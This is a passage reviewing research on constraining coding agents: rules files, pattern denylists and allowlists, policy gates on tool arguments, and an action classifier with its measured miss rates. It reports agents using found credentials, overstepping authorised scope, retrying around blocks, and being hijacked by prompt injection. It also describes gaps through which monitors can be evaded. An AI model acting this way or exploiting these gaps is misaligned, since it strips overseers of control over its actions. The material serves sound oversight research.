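Compliance also depends on what a rule demands. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four coding agents on open-source projects that restrict AI-written contributions. The agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs without prompting. An agent can disclose its use of AI and still finish the task, and quoting the policy raised compliance with a disclosure rule, to 77% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Other rules required the agent to give up the task by refusing it or handing it to a person. Compliance with these was 0% for all four agents before the prohibition was quoted. Afterwards, refusal stayed at 0% for three of them and rose to 10% for GPT-5.5.

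Agents attempt forbidden actions far less often when a task can be completed in an acceptable way. Dhuri tested three coding agents on four temptations, including a destructive shortcut and a planted instruction, with a gate that blocked and logged forbidden requests. The agents attempted forbidden actions in 5 of 90 steps, three times without a rules file and twice with one. All five attempts came from OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. There were too few attempts to determine whether the rules file made a difference.

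### Rules in long sessions

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested how well twelve models kept following rules as a scripted debugging session grew longer. Near the start, each model read a policy with eight formatting rules, of which three required something in every reply and five prohibited something. After five to 25 turns, the script asked for a long incident report. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included the required incident number every time. Three of the four models for which Gamage had figures on individual rules showed this difference between prohibitions and requirements. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, followed both almost perfectly.

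Gamage attributes the decline to the growing volume of text, which weakens the model's attention to the policy. Another possible influence is that each reply that includes the incident number leaves an example in the context for the model to copy, while obeying a prohibition leaves none. Whatever the cause, an operator who sees the required markers in every reply may wrongly assume that the model is still obeying the prohibitions.

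These were formatting rules, chosen because safety training does not reinforce them. A ban on revealing passwords may last longer because safety training does reinforce it, but Gamage did not test this. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found a similar trend in coding work, where the odds of following an instruction fell by about 5.6% with each additional function the agent wrote. But the decline was uneven, and the researchers noticed it only during the analysis.

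Shortening the context may not help. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which measured task success rather than obedience to rules, found that success declined with the number of dependent steps and that compressing the context made the decline steeper. Repeating the rule looks more promising, since Gamage found that putting the constraints back into the context in time restored compliance. However, models follow each rule less reliably as the list grows, and project rules files do tend to grow, according to *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026).

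### Is the user's authority missing from the input?

Better models might repair all of these failures. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that the difficulty goes deeper. A harmful text is harmful whoever asked for it, so a model can learn from examples which outputs to withhold. An action is different. The same command to delete an account is correct if the user authorised it and a serious breach if not. Write $\text{auth}(a)$ for the authority that an action $a$ exercises and $A$ for the authority that the user granted. The action stays within bounds only if

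$$\text{auth}(a) \subseteq A$$

Li and Zhao hold that the text the model receives does not contain $A$. If so, training on inputs and outputs could only teach a model to react to surface signs of danger, and something outside the model would have to make the comparison with $A$.

Li and Zhao draw part of their evidence from *FORTIS* (2026), their benchmark of whether agents choose the narrowest capability that will do the job. They report that the strongest model chose wrongly in more than one in three requests at the first stage, and that fewer than 15% of requests stayed within the minimum capability from start to finish. They attribute this to how tools are designed. A narrow tool needs details such as which folder to search, while a broad one needs few or none and so is easier to call.

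The user can write $A$ into the context. Li and Zhao are right that the command does not contain the user's permission, but the model's input may still contain it, because the input includes the user's request. *MobileGrail* (2026), a study of safety checks for phone agents, treats the request as the source of authority. On its reading, telling an agent to do what Ella says does not authorise a new payment to Ella, but a request to pay her up to a set amount does.

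Li and Zhao's own examples support the reply. In one, planted text contains a request to delete a user's account as part of a test. A model trained to resist prompt injection carried out 78% of such attacks, while the model without that training refused the deletion. Something in the input must have let the second model tell that it should refuse. *FORTIS* can mark one tool as the right choice only if the request and tool descriptions identify it. Both results look more like failures to use the available information than proof that it was missing.

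In Lee and colleagues' comparison, violations without pressure fell from 32.2% to 4.7% when the user stated the rule. But *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) collected 44 real cases in which agents went beyond the scope set by their instructions.

Users also leave a great deal unwritten. "Handle my travel", an example from *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), sets no spending limit and doesn't say whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket. Technical access does not settle what the agent may do. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that access to a shared calendar does not give an agent authority to cancel somebody else's meeting. But an external check has the same difficulty, because somebody must write $A$ for it too. Li and Zhao list this first among their open problems. The advantage of the external check is that it makes a dependable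 comparison once $A$ exists in a precise form.

The argument is stronger for the other side of the formula, the authority that an action exercises. At PocketOS, the most important fact was how much the token could do. Crane did not know this, and the agent's instructions did not include it. Only Railway's system held that information. People cannot put facts they do not know into a rules file. A rule against using credentials from unrelated files would still have helped, because an agent that obeyed it would not have relied on the token's limits.

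### What instructions do well

A rule like that one can cover cases nobody listed, which is the main strength of instructions. It applies to a token in a backup file, a password in an old log or a key in a colleague's notes, provided the model recognises the resemblance. Some models can also judge between conflicting texts. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) had agents log in to a server that displayed a notice telling them to leave. When the prompt said they were authorised, Claude Code still left every time, while GPT-4o left in 20% of runs.

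The same flexibility lets a model apply a rule too widely. Dhuri's rules file included one rule to add idempotency keys (identifiers that stop a repeated request from taking effect twice) and another to do exactly what the task specified. The two rules conflicted on these tasks. Three agents followed the task, but Codex CLI, running GPT-6.1 Sol, added the keys, and its score on the hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%.

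Instructions also add no separate review step. They lengthen the model's input, but the added cost can be small. In Dhuri's test, the rules file added about three US cents to a three-step job in Claude Code, and a neutral file of the same length added about as much.

An instruction can also keep an agent from proposing an action at all. In one of Dhuri's tests, OpenCode ran five times without the rules file and each time used an access token it had found in the project. In five runs with the file, that token never reached the service, though the agent made one attempt with a different token, which the gate blocked. Five runs are too few to establish the effect, but using a found token is close to what went wrong at PocketOS. An agent that never tries to use the token also has no rejection to work around. In Davidovich and colleagues' tests, where agents discovered each limit by running into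 it, even the successful runs used 26% more language-model tokens than successful runs without restrictions. Telling the agents about the limits in advance might have avoided some of that extra use, though the researchers did not test this.

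## Pattern rules and checks on tool arguments

Comparing an agent's proposed action with rules written in advance takes less computation than other checks. For shell commands, these are usually lists of pattern rules. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes the order in which several terminal agents apply them. The program first compares the command with a denylist and refuses it if any rule matches. Otherwise, it checks the allowlist and runs the command immediately if a rule matches. If the command is on neither list, the user decides whether to run it, or in some products an action classifier does.

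Suppose a project's denylist contains `git push`, which sends work to the shared server, and its allowlist contains `git commit` and `npm test`. The agent can run the tests or record a change on the user's machine without asking. If it tries to push, the program blocks it. If it tries to install a new package, which is on neither list, the user gets a prompt.

Products check the denylist first but differ on what comes next. Claude Code also has ask rules, which force a prompt. Anthropic's documentation gives the order as deny, ask, allow, and the first match decides. Docker's agent checks deny, then allow, then ask. OpenAI's *Rules*, the documentation for command rules in its coding agent Codex, states that the strictest matching rule applies. A command that matches both an ask rule and an allow rule therefore triggers a prompt in Claude Code and Codex but runs without one in Docker's agent.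 Someone who copies rules from Claude Code or Codex to Docker's agent could lose a confirmation step without noticing.

One line of shell text can contain several commands, so the program has to split the line before it applies the rules. Claude Code runs such a line without a prompt only if it can approve every part, and refuses the whole line if any part matches a deny rule. Codex splits simple lines in the same way, but treats a more complicated script as a single command, so an allow rule for the first command in the script does not approve the rest. A Codex rule can also include examples of commands that should and should not match, and Codex tests the rule against them when it loads the file.

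### What a pattern rule reads

Chen and Lin define a deny rule as a function of a command $c$ and its arguments $a$, and a denylist $L$ blocks the command if at least one of its rules matches:

$$L \text{ blocks } (c, a) \iff r(c, a) = \text{true for some } r \in L$$

They define an operation separately, as a change in the state of the machine, such as the disappearance of a file. A rule is meant to prevent an operation, but it can test only $c$ and $a$, which are text, so whoever writes the rule has to guess which commands perform the operation. Many commands can perform the same operation, and the effect of some commands depends on the files in the workspace.

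A denylist also allows anything it does not name. Chen and Lin tested 1,709 denylists from public projects in June 2026 and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% did not fully block what they were meant to block. Anthropic states in its documentation that a deny rule on a shell command covers the form that Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". For restrictions that must hold however the command is written, Anthropic recommends a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files and network addresses that a command can reach.

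Denylists are still useful against ordinary mistakes, because an agent with no reason to avoid a rule will mostly write a command in its usual form, which is the form the rule's author had in mind. Denylists are weaker against a hijacked agent, because an attacker can look for gaps in the rules. An agent without hostile intent can also find a gap if it looks for a workaround after a block, as agents did in Davidovich and colleagues' tests.

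Omitting a command from an allowlist is safer than omitting one from a denylist, because the system asks the user before running a command that isn't on the allowlist. Allowlists fail when an entry is too broad, and frequent prompts give users a reason to add broad entries.

### How users loosen the rules

Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had added a rule to allow some shell commands. It reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had allowed a programming-language interpreter, which runs whatever code the agent gives it. Anthropic regards such a rule as essentially equivalent to allowing any shell command. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

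The wording leaves it unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had added a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who added a rule had in effect allowed everything; if not, about 24% of active users had done so. Either way, many users had allowlists that no longer restricted much. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

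The design of the prompt helps to explain this. Users can approve a shell command once, or choose not to be asked about it again. The second choice saves an allow rule that applies to every future session in that repository. Codex likewise writes to the user's rules file when they add a command to the allowlist from the interface. A user who wants to get on with a task can therefore create a standing permission in the middle of it. To limit the risk, Claude Code offers the lasting option only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow, and OpenAI tells users to review the rules Codex proposes before accepting them. But users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, so few probably review a proposed rule closely.

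It is therefore important to check the denylist first. In Claude Code, an allow rule cannot override a deny rule, even if the allow rule is more specific, so an organisation's central deny rules still apply whatever its employees approve. Auto mode similarly protects its classifier by ignoring allow rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run.

Replacing broad patterns with narrower ones is a poor remedy. Anthropic says that shell patterns that try to restrict a command's arguments are fragile, and suggests using a hook instead. A hook is a user-supplied program that Claude Code runs before each tool call. It can apply any test the user can program, then block the call, force a prompt or let the call proceed. For a shell command, however, the hook still has to determine from the text what the command will do.

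### A worked policy check

The problem is much easier when the agent has a specific tool for the job. A typed tool accepts a few named arguments, each of a fixed kind, such as an order number or an amount of money. The program can then test the values directly. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, call such a test a gate and define it as a function of the tool's name, its arguments and the state of the database:

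$$g(\text{tool}, \text{arguments}, \text{state}) \rightarrow \{\text{allow}, \text{reject}\}$$

A gate in their sense calls no model and changes no data. Suppose a shop's policy is that the agent may refund an order only if the order is under 30 days old and belongs to the customer in the conversation. If $u$ is the customer who logged in and $o$ is the order, the gate is

$$\text{allow refund}(o) \iff \text{owner}(o) = u \;\wedge\; \text{today} - \text{placed}(o) < 30 \text{ days}$$

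A customer asks for a refund on order 4417 and says it arrived last week. The agent calls the refund tool with that order number. Before the tool runs, the gate looks up the order and finds that it belongs to this customer, who placed it 41 days ago. The order meets the first condition but not the second, so the gate rejects the call and returns the reason to the agent. The agent can then explain the policy or offer something else.

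In one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, a customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. The gate never reads the conversation, so the false information cannot affect it. Across several model settings, agents with gates completed this task correctly in 16 of 16 runs, while no configuration without gates did so in more than one in 16.

This works only if the facts come from somewhere the agent cannot influence. In the refund gate, $u$ has to come from the login system. If the agent filled it in, the gate would compare the order's owner with the agent's own claim. *LEANGUARD*, which tests calls against rules in a formal language, takes its facts from a snapshot of the database and does not count text in tool results as evidence.

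Whoever writes a check must also decide what happens when a fact is missing. For example, the refund gate cannot evaluate its second condition if the order has no date. *LEANGUARD* denies the call in such a case. By contrast, Reddy and colleagues' program lets the call through when a gate crashes, so that a fault in a gate never blocks legitimate work. Their choice is reasonable for a research test of task success, but riskier for a tool that moves money.

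The check gives the same result whenever the facts are the same, and a developer can read it to see which refunds it will allow. But it covers only the tools and conditions it was written for. The refund gate would pass a refund of twice the price on a valid order, because nobody wrote a condition on the amount. It would not run if the agent issued store credit through a different tool, and it would not stop the agent from promising the customer a refund in writing. *LEANGUARD* reports that when the harm lay in the agent's reply, 30.2% of attacks on customer-service and travel agents still succeeded with the checks on, compared with 41.0% with them off.

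### How many written rules can become checks

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, studied how much of a written policy can be enforced by symbolic guardrails, their term for a family of programmed safeguards that includes policy checks. They sorted the requirements in the written policies of three benchmarks by whether a program could enforce them. The benchmarks were the airline part of τ²-bench, where an agent changes and cancels bookings for simulated customers; CAR-bench, which tests an in-car voice assistant; and MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for medical records.

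| Benchmark | Requirements in scope | Enforceable by a program | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (airline) | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| Total | 126 | 93 | 74% |

Most of the enforceable requirements needed only simple methods. In the airline policy, 81% of them needed only a check on a tool's arguments, such as whether a ticket belongs to the person who wants to cancel it. Others needed a confirmation screen that the program itself displays, or a fixed message template. Only five of the 93 needed more complex methods, such as tracking the order of events or the flow of information between tools.

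A program cannot easily check the remaining requirements, such as those about the agent's tone, invented information, and the order in which the agent collects details from the customer. Some depended on common sense. For example, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and a program cannot reliably recognise an explicit request in free conversation. Hong and colleagues point out that a developer could instead block the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". That rule is easy to enforce, but it would frustrate a customer who phrased the request differently.

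The 74% applies to policies already written precisely enough to check, which are rare. Of the 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 61% had no stated requirements and another 24% had only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word. Only seven had verifiable requirements, and in five of those the requirements applied across tasks. Those five benchmarks all tested agents with a narrow job and a limited set of tools. None tested a general-purpose agent with a command line, so the result is weak evidence about products such as Claude Code.

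MedAgentBench had no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues generated one with language models. This medical policy was the least enforceable of the three, even though they had asked for verifiable rules, which could have inflated the share of enforceable requirements. Without the medical policy, that share would be 59 of 69, or 86%.

### Violations and task success

Hong and colleagues then ran agents on the three benchmarks with and without enforcing the checks. In the runs without enforcement, the checks recorded violations but did not block them. Every agent had the full policy in its system prompt.

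| Benchmark and agent model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, no checks | Task success, no checks | Task success, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-bench airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5, specific tools | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5, generic web requests | 39% | 64% | 67% |
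| MedAgentBench with a manipulative user, GPT-5, specific tools | 62% | not measured | not measured |
| MedAgentBench with a manipulative user, GPT-5, generic web requests | 78% | not measured | not measured |

With the checks on, no runs broke an enforceable rule. This result was guaranteed because the same code defined violations and blocked them, so it shows only that the code ran. The informative figures are the violation rates without enforcement and the changes in task success.

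The violation rates are probably somewhat too high. Some checks needed a fact that the original tool did not take as input, such as the customer's identifier, so the researchers rewound the run and asked the agent to supply it. If the agent could not, they counted the run as unsafe, although the call may have been harmless. CAR-bench needed no such additions, so its 21% is the figure in the table least affected by this overcounting.

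Task success rose in every comparison, but the rise was statistically significant only on CAR-bench and on MedAgentBench with specific tools. Even so, the results are evidence against the common worry that such checks make an agent much less useful. Hong and colleagues suggest that a rejection helps because it identifies the rule that the call broke, so the agent can then try something acceptable.

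The MedAgentBench rows also show that typed tools can reduce violations by themselves. When the researchers replaced two generic web-request tools with eight specific ones and enforced no rules, violations fell from 39% to 23% with an ordinary user and from 78% to 62% with a manipulative one. Task success was 59% instead of 64%, so the change may have made the agent less able to complete its tasks.

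### When a block helps the agent finish

Reddy and colleagues looked more closely at why blocking an action might raise task success, using the same airline tasks. The tools in these tasks are permissive. For example, the cancellation tool cancels any existing booking, even if the airline's policy forbids it. The agent gets no error message and reports success, but the database is wrong and the benchmark counts the task as failed. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of failures were silent in this way.

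The researchers wrote four gates, each of which blocked one type of action: cancellations that the policy did not allow, wrong baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent had not read. GPT-4o mini completed 29.6% of tasks over 250 runs without gates and 42.0% with them. A second round with three times as many runs gave almost the same result, 30.8% and 43.1%. The gain came mostly from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The agent also became more consistent, succeeding in all five attempts on 26% of tasks with gates, compared with 8% without them.

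GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%. Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points, so the true gain could be close to zero. But the gates rejected at least one call in 43 of the 250 runs, so this stronger model was still attempting changes that their rules prohibited.

Part of the gain probably reflects how the benchmark scores its tasks. If the correct response to a customer is to leave the booking alone, a gate that blocks the change achieves most of what the task requires. A company would still want that result, but it doesn't show that the agent got better at serving customers with legitimate requests.

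The gates did not help where the tools already enforced the rules. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, a forbidden cancellation produces an error and changes nothing. With gates, the success rate on eight of these tasks was 57.8%, down from 62.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers attribute most of the drop to a mistake in one of their gates, which rejected corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. On part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of whether models call tools correctly, a gate blocked nothing in 200 cases.

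Even a correct block did not always lead to a completed task. In all five attempts at one airline task, a gate rejected the agent's call, and the agent kept running into the rejection until it failed. A gate can also encode its rule badly. Reddy and colleagues compared each rejected call with the benchmark's reference solution. The cancellation gate was right in all 161 of its rejections, but the baggage gate was right in only 2 of 42. Both were deterministic, so the baggage gate repeated its mistake whenever the same facts came up. In an audit of five candidate gates, only removing the cancellation gate lowered task success.

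*LEANGUARD* found no gain in task completion. It tested five of Alibaba's Qwen models on τ²-bench's airline, retail and telecom tasks. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without checks and 70.9% with checks that explained each rejection, a difference that chance could explain. With checks that gave no reason, they completed 68.9%, a small but significant drop from the rate without checks. These checks had less to correct, since only about 2% of the unguarded runs included a call that broke the formal rules, went through and changed something. Together, the two studies suggest that checks raise task success when agents would otherwise make many silent errors, and slightly lower it when they would not.

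A strict policy can reduce success on legitimate tasks by much more than that. In a separate test against prompt injection, *LEANGUARD* gave its agents permission to read data but not to change it. Attacks in which the user's own request was malicious fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, largely because so many of them required changing data. In the telecom part of the test, where legitimate tasks rarely required changes, success on them stayed at about 75% and attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

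### Turning a policy into code

Translating a long written policy into checks by hand takes a long time. Hong and colleagues wrote checks for 23 of the 88 rules in their medical policy. Ten more were enforceable in principle but needed a medical expert, for instance to list the acceptable dosage units for each drug. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) used a language model to translate the same policy into Cedar, a language for access rules, and covered more of it than the handwritten checks.

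Automatically translating a policy into formal rules introduces errors. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends checking, before enforcing the rules, that every relevant requirement has at least one formal rule and that every formal rule has a basis in the policy text. A failed check can also mean that the original policy was ambiguous, in which case a person has to decide what it means.

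In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured how often such errors occur in a system their company developed. A language model read the τ²-bench policies and proposed rules, and an ordinary program then looked for rules that could not work. The program repaired or rejected 37% of the proposals for the airline and 13% of those for the retailer. One proposal turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two the agent needed for authentication. Another required the customer's confirmation before the agent could look up a flight's status.

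After these repairs, the rules cut the share of data-changing calls that violated the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail tasks. The airline policy requires the customer to confirm changes. If that means one confirmation can cover several changes, the airline violation rate without the rules is 36.8%, not 66.3%.

Yu and colleagues also tested NOMOS on banking tasks from AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark. The compiled rules let the agent send money only to recipients whom the user had named or had paid before. The attack success rate fell from 46.5% to zero, but in 8 of 288 attacks the agent sent the money to someone else in the account's payment history, which the rules allow. The rules also blocked some legitimate work. One user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the rules blocked the payment because the recipient's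 account number appeared only in that file. They block such account numbers even when the bill is real, because attackers can also plant instructions in files.

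## Classifiers that judge each action

Policy checks work poorly on shell commands and vague requests such as "clean up old branches". An action classifier can handle both because it reads the proposed action alongside the user's words. But developers can't tell from its rules exactly which actions it will allow, so they have to measure its errors. The best-documented action classifier is the one in Claude Code's auto mode.

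### The path of one action

In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent trying to share a script for debugging wrote a command that would have published it on GitHub Gist, a website for sharing code. Suppose the agent had first read the script and corrected a line in it.

Neither of those earlier steps would go to the classifier. Claude Code immediately runs any tool on a fixed list of those that cannot change anything, such as file reading and text search. It also runs most edits inside the project folder without review, because routine coding would otherwise wait for the classifier at every step and users can inspect the edits afterwards through version control. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, writes to protected paths, which hold the repository's own records and Claude Code's configuration, still go to the classifier, even if the user has a rule that allows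 them.

The upload is a shell command, so Claude Code first compares it with the user's permission rules. A matching narrow allow rule would let it run without review. Anthropic acknowledges that a rule written for a harmless use of a command may also cover a destructive one. An optional setting suspends all shell allow rules in auto mode and sends nearly every shell command to the classifier, which makes the agent slower.

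If no rule covers the upload, it goes to the classifier's cautious first pass. The model outputs a single token, yes to block or no to allow, without written reasoning. If the output is no, the command runs. If it is yes, the model runs again with a different final instruction, to reason carefully before deciding. The rest of the prompt is identical, so the server can reuse most of its work from the first pass. Only flagged actions need written reasoning, which keeps the average computation per action low.

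### How the rules combine

The classifier's prompt is a fixed template where an organisation or user can describe trusted systems, actions to block, and exceptions. In March 2026, it came with more than twenty block rules, which covered destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. The exceptions were narrow, such as letting the agent install packages that the project already listed or push to the session's working branch.

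Anthropic has since divided the block rules into hard ones, which nothing can override, and soft ones, which an exception or the user can. If $H$ means that a hard rule matches the action, $S$ that a soft rule matches, $E$ that an exception applies, and $U$ that the user asked for this exact action, then the intended logic is

$$\text{block} \iff H \;\lor\; (S \land \neg E \land \neg U)$$

Under the March rules, the upload matched a block rule, no exception applied and the user had not asked for it, so the classifier should have blocked it. Anthropic now puts sending code or secrets outside the organisation in the hard category, so even an explicit request would not allow the upload. The user would have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

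The formula makes the process look more exact than it is, because the rules are all in ordinary prose and the classifier has to judge whether each one applies. The fixed part of the prompt tells the classifier to consider an action's real effect and not just its wording, to treat a chain of commands as one action, and to evaluate what a program does if the agent writes it and then runs it. This is partly why it is reasonable to let project edits skip review. The edits stay in the record that the classifier reads, so it can take them into account when the agent later tries to run the edited file.

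The test of user intent treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and does not count a question such as "can we fix this?" as an instruction. This strictness is the main defence against overeager actions, which usually serve the user's goal and would pass a looser test of relevance.

An agent can also delegate work to a second agent, called a subagent, which complicates the test. The subagent receives its task in the place where a user's message would be, so anything in it looks authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the main agent hands it over, then checks each of the subagent's actions. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its whole history of actions, in case something the subagent read hijacked it partway through. If this last review finds a problem, the main agent gets a warning along with the results,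 but by then the subagent's actions have already run.

### What the classifier reads

In the March design, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withheld the agent's prose and tool results to guard against persuasion and prompt injection. When Anthropic included them, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that the longer record was harder to read and gave the agent's own account more influence. When the classifier received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest unsafe actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons, and its set of overeager actions had only 52 cases, so a few cases could account for the differences.

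Removing tool results also removes facts that the classifier needs. For example, an agent may write a command that deletes a folder whose name came from an earlier command's output. The classifier cannot see that output, so it cannot tell what the command would delete. Since version 2.1.205, Claude Code's default rules have blocked forced deletions of this kind until the agent writes out the full path or the user names it. The classifier has a similar problem when an agent pushes code to a repository, because code that is safe to send to a private repository may be a serious leak in a public one.

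To remedy this, Anthropic has Claude Code give the classifier selected facts, such as the result of its check for uncommitted work. Claude Code also checks whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted. Users can write a hook that attaches a note to a tool result for the classifier to read.

Text from a repository can still influence the classifier, because the classifier reads the project's CLAUDE.md. However, it ignores auto-mode settings stored in the project folder, so a downloaded repository cannot add its own exceptions that way. The classifier trusts only the remotes that were in place when the session started. Before version 2.1.200, it also trusted remotes that the agent added during the session.

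### After a block

A blocked agent receives the denial as a tool result, with an instruction to look for a safer method and not to work around the block. In the Gist case, it might ask the user where to share the script. At first the denial included the classifier's reason, but since version 2.1.208 most sessions have shown only a fixed phrase or the name of the rule. The shorter message makes it harder for the agent to find an acceptable alternative, and may reduce the number of tasks it completes, as unexplained rejections did in *LEANGUARD*'s tests.

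After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. An allowed action resets the count of consecutive denials but not the total. False blocks alone should rarely cause a pause. With a false-block rate of 0.4% and independent errors, the chance of blocking all of any given three acceptable actions is about one in 16 million, and 20 false blocks would take about 5,000 actions. A pause therefore suggests that the agent keeps trying something unsafe or that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually happen because the classifier lacks this information.

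The limit of three denials in a row offers less protection against a persistent agent. If the classifier misses 17% of unsafe actions and its errors are independent, an agent that keeps trying until it reaches the limit gets an unsafe action through 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower when the agent repeats nearly the same action, because the classifier is likely to give the same answer.

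Claude Code can also run with nobody available to answer a prompt. In March, it ended such a run when the agent reached the limit. According to later documentation, the blocked action does not run but the agent keeps working. A few false blocks therefore no longer end a long job, but the agent can also make more attempts, each of which still needs the classifier's approval.

### The March 2026 results

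At the time, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic tested each pass on its employees' ordinary tool calls, the 52 overeager actions and the synthetic data leaks, many of which were disguised.

| What Anthropic counted | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks among 10,000 real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

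The second pass can only release actions that the first has flagged, so it cannot raise the false-block rate or lower the miss rate. It released about 95% of the false alarms, 11% of the overeager actions that the first pass had caught, and 4% of the data leaks. If 20 of every 10,000 actions were unsafe overeager ones, adding the second pass would let about two more of them run and prevent about 800 false blocks.

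That is a good tradeoff for a tool that people leave running for hours, but the misses are still a concern. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number". It considers auto mode a substantial improvement over running the agent with no checks, but arguably a step backwards from carefully reviewing every action.

The false-block figure may be too low, because Anthropic does not say whether the 10,000 calls included file reads and project edits, which skip the classifier. If they did, the classifier blocked a larger share of the acceptable actions it reviewed. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, reports that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included a denial, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But false blocks alone could produce that share. At a false-block rate of 0.4% and with independent errors, about 10% of sessions with 26 reviewed actions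 would contain at least one false block.

### What 52 cases can support

The 95% interval around the 17% miss rate comes from a standard method for proportions, the Wilson interval. It takes the observed rate $\hat{p}$, the number of cases $n$ and a constant $z$, which is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

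With $\hat{p} = 9/52$ and $n = 52$, the interval for the classifier's miss rate on overeager actions runs from 9.4% to 29.7%. Anthropic would need roughly 220 cases to estimate the rate to within about five percentage points either way. The synthetic set is much larger, so its interval is narrower, at 4.4% to 7.3%.

The 6.6% for the first pass is harder to interpret, because 6.6% of 52 actions is 3.4, which is not a whole number. Anthropic does not explain the figure, but may have averaged several runs.

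A sample this small is also a poor basis for choosing between similar classifiers. Suppose a new version caught four of the nine missed actions and everything the old version caught. The miss rate would fall from 17% to 10%, but the drop could be due to chance. If two equally good versions disagreed on four of the actions, the same version would catch all four one time in eight.

The interval accounts only for chance variation and assumes that the 52 actions are a random sample of all overeager actions. The sample omits actions that looked innocent to both the user and later reviewers, and a classifier may also miss those more often. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first pass and to decide what the classifier should read, so the classifier may perform worse on new cases. Both problems suggest that the true miss rate in March was higher than 17%, though the data cannot show by how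 much.

### Changes since March

Auto mode became the default on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans in August, after tests that included a comparison with human approvers. Anthropic has since made it the default on every plan and provider for interactive terminal sessions and for VS Code, a code editor, starting with version 2.1.283. Anthropic's documentation does not date that version, but it appeared between 26 August and 12 November, when *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) lists versions 2.1.246 and 2.1.322 as current, respectively. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps from the following week. Unattended runs still start in manual mode unless the user chooses otherwise.

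Some of the rules have also become looser. In March, the classifier blocked direct pushes to a project's main branch, but since version 2.1.211 it has allowed pushes to any branch of the working repository except those whose names mark them as deployment targets. It still checks what the push contains, for example whether a change would expose secrets when an automated process later runs it. Anthropic has also added many rules, including ones against the agent disabling security tests or approving its own changes.

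The classifier no longer reviews some of the most dangerous commands. By default, Claude Code applies separate rules to recognised deletions of critical paths, such as a user's entire home directory. A fixed rule suits these cases better because the harm is clear and hardly any user would want the action.

The classifier's default model has also changed and is now Claude Sonnet 5, though users have been able to select another since version 2.1.302. In many sessions, Anthropic's server reviews actions during its ordinary exchange with the agent, and Claude Code no longer sends separate requests to a classifier. Anthropic's configuration guide says the classifier does not read command output when Claude Code sends the request itself, but that statement doesn't cover reviews by the server.

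The classifier now has a different model and different rules, so the March results no longer describe the version that people use. Anthropic's August announcement gives no new results for those three tests, but it reports a two-week trial by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it the facts about repositories described above. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught.

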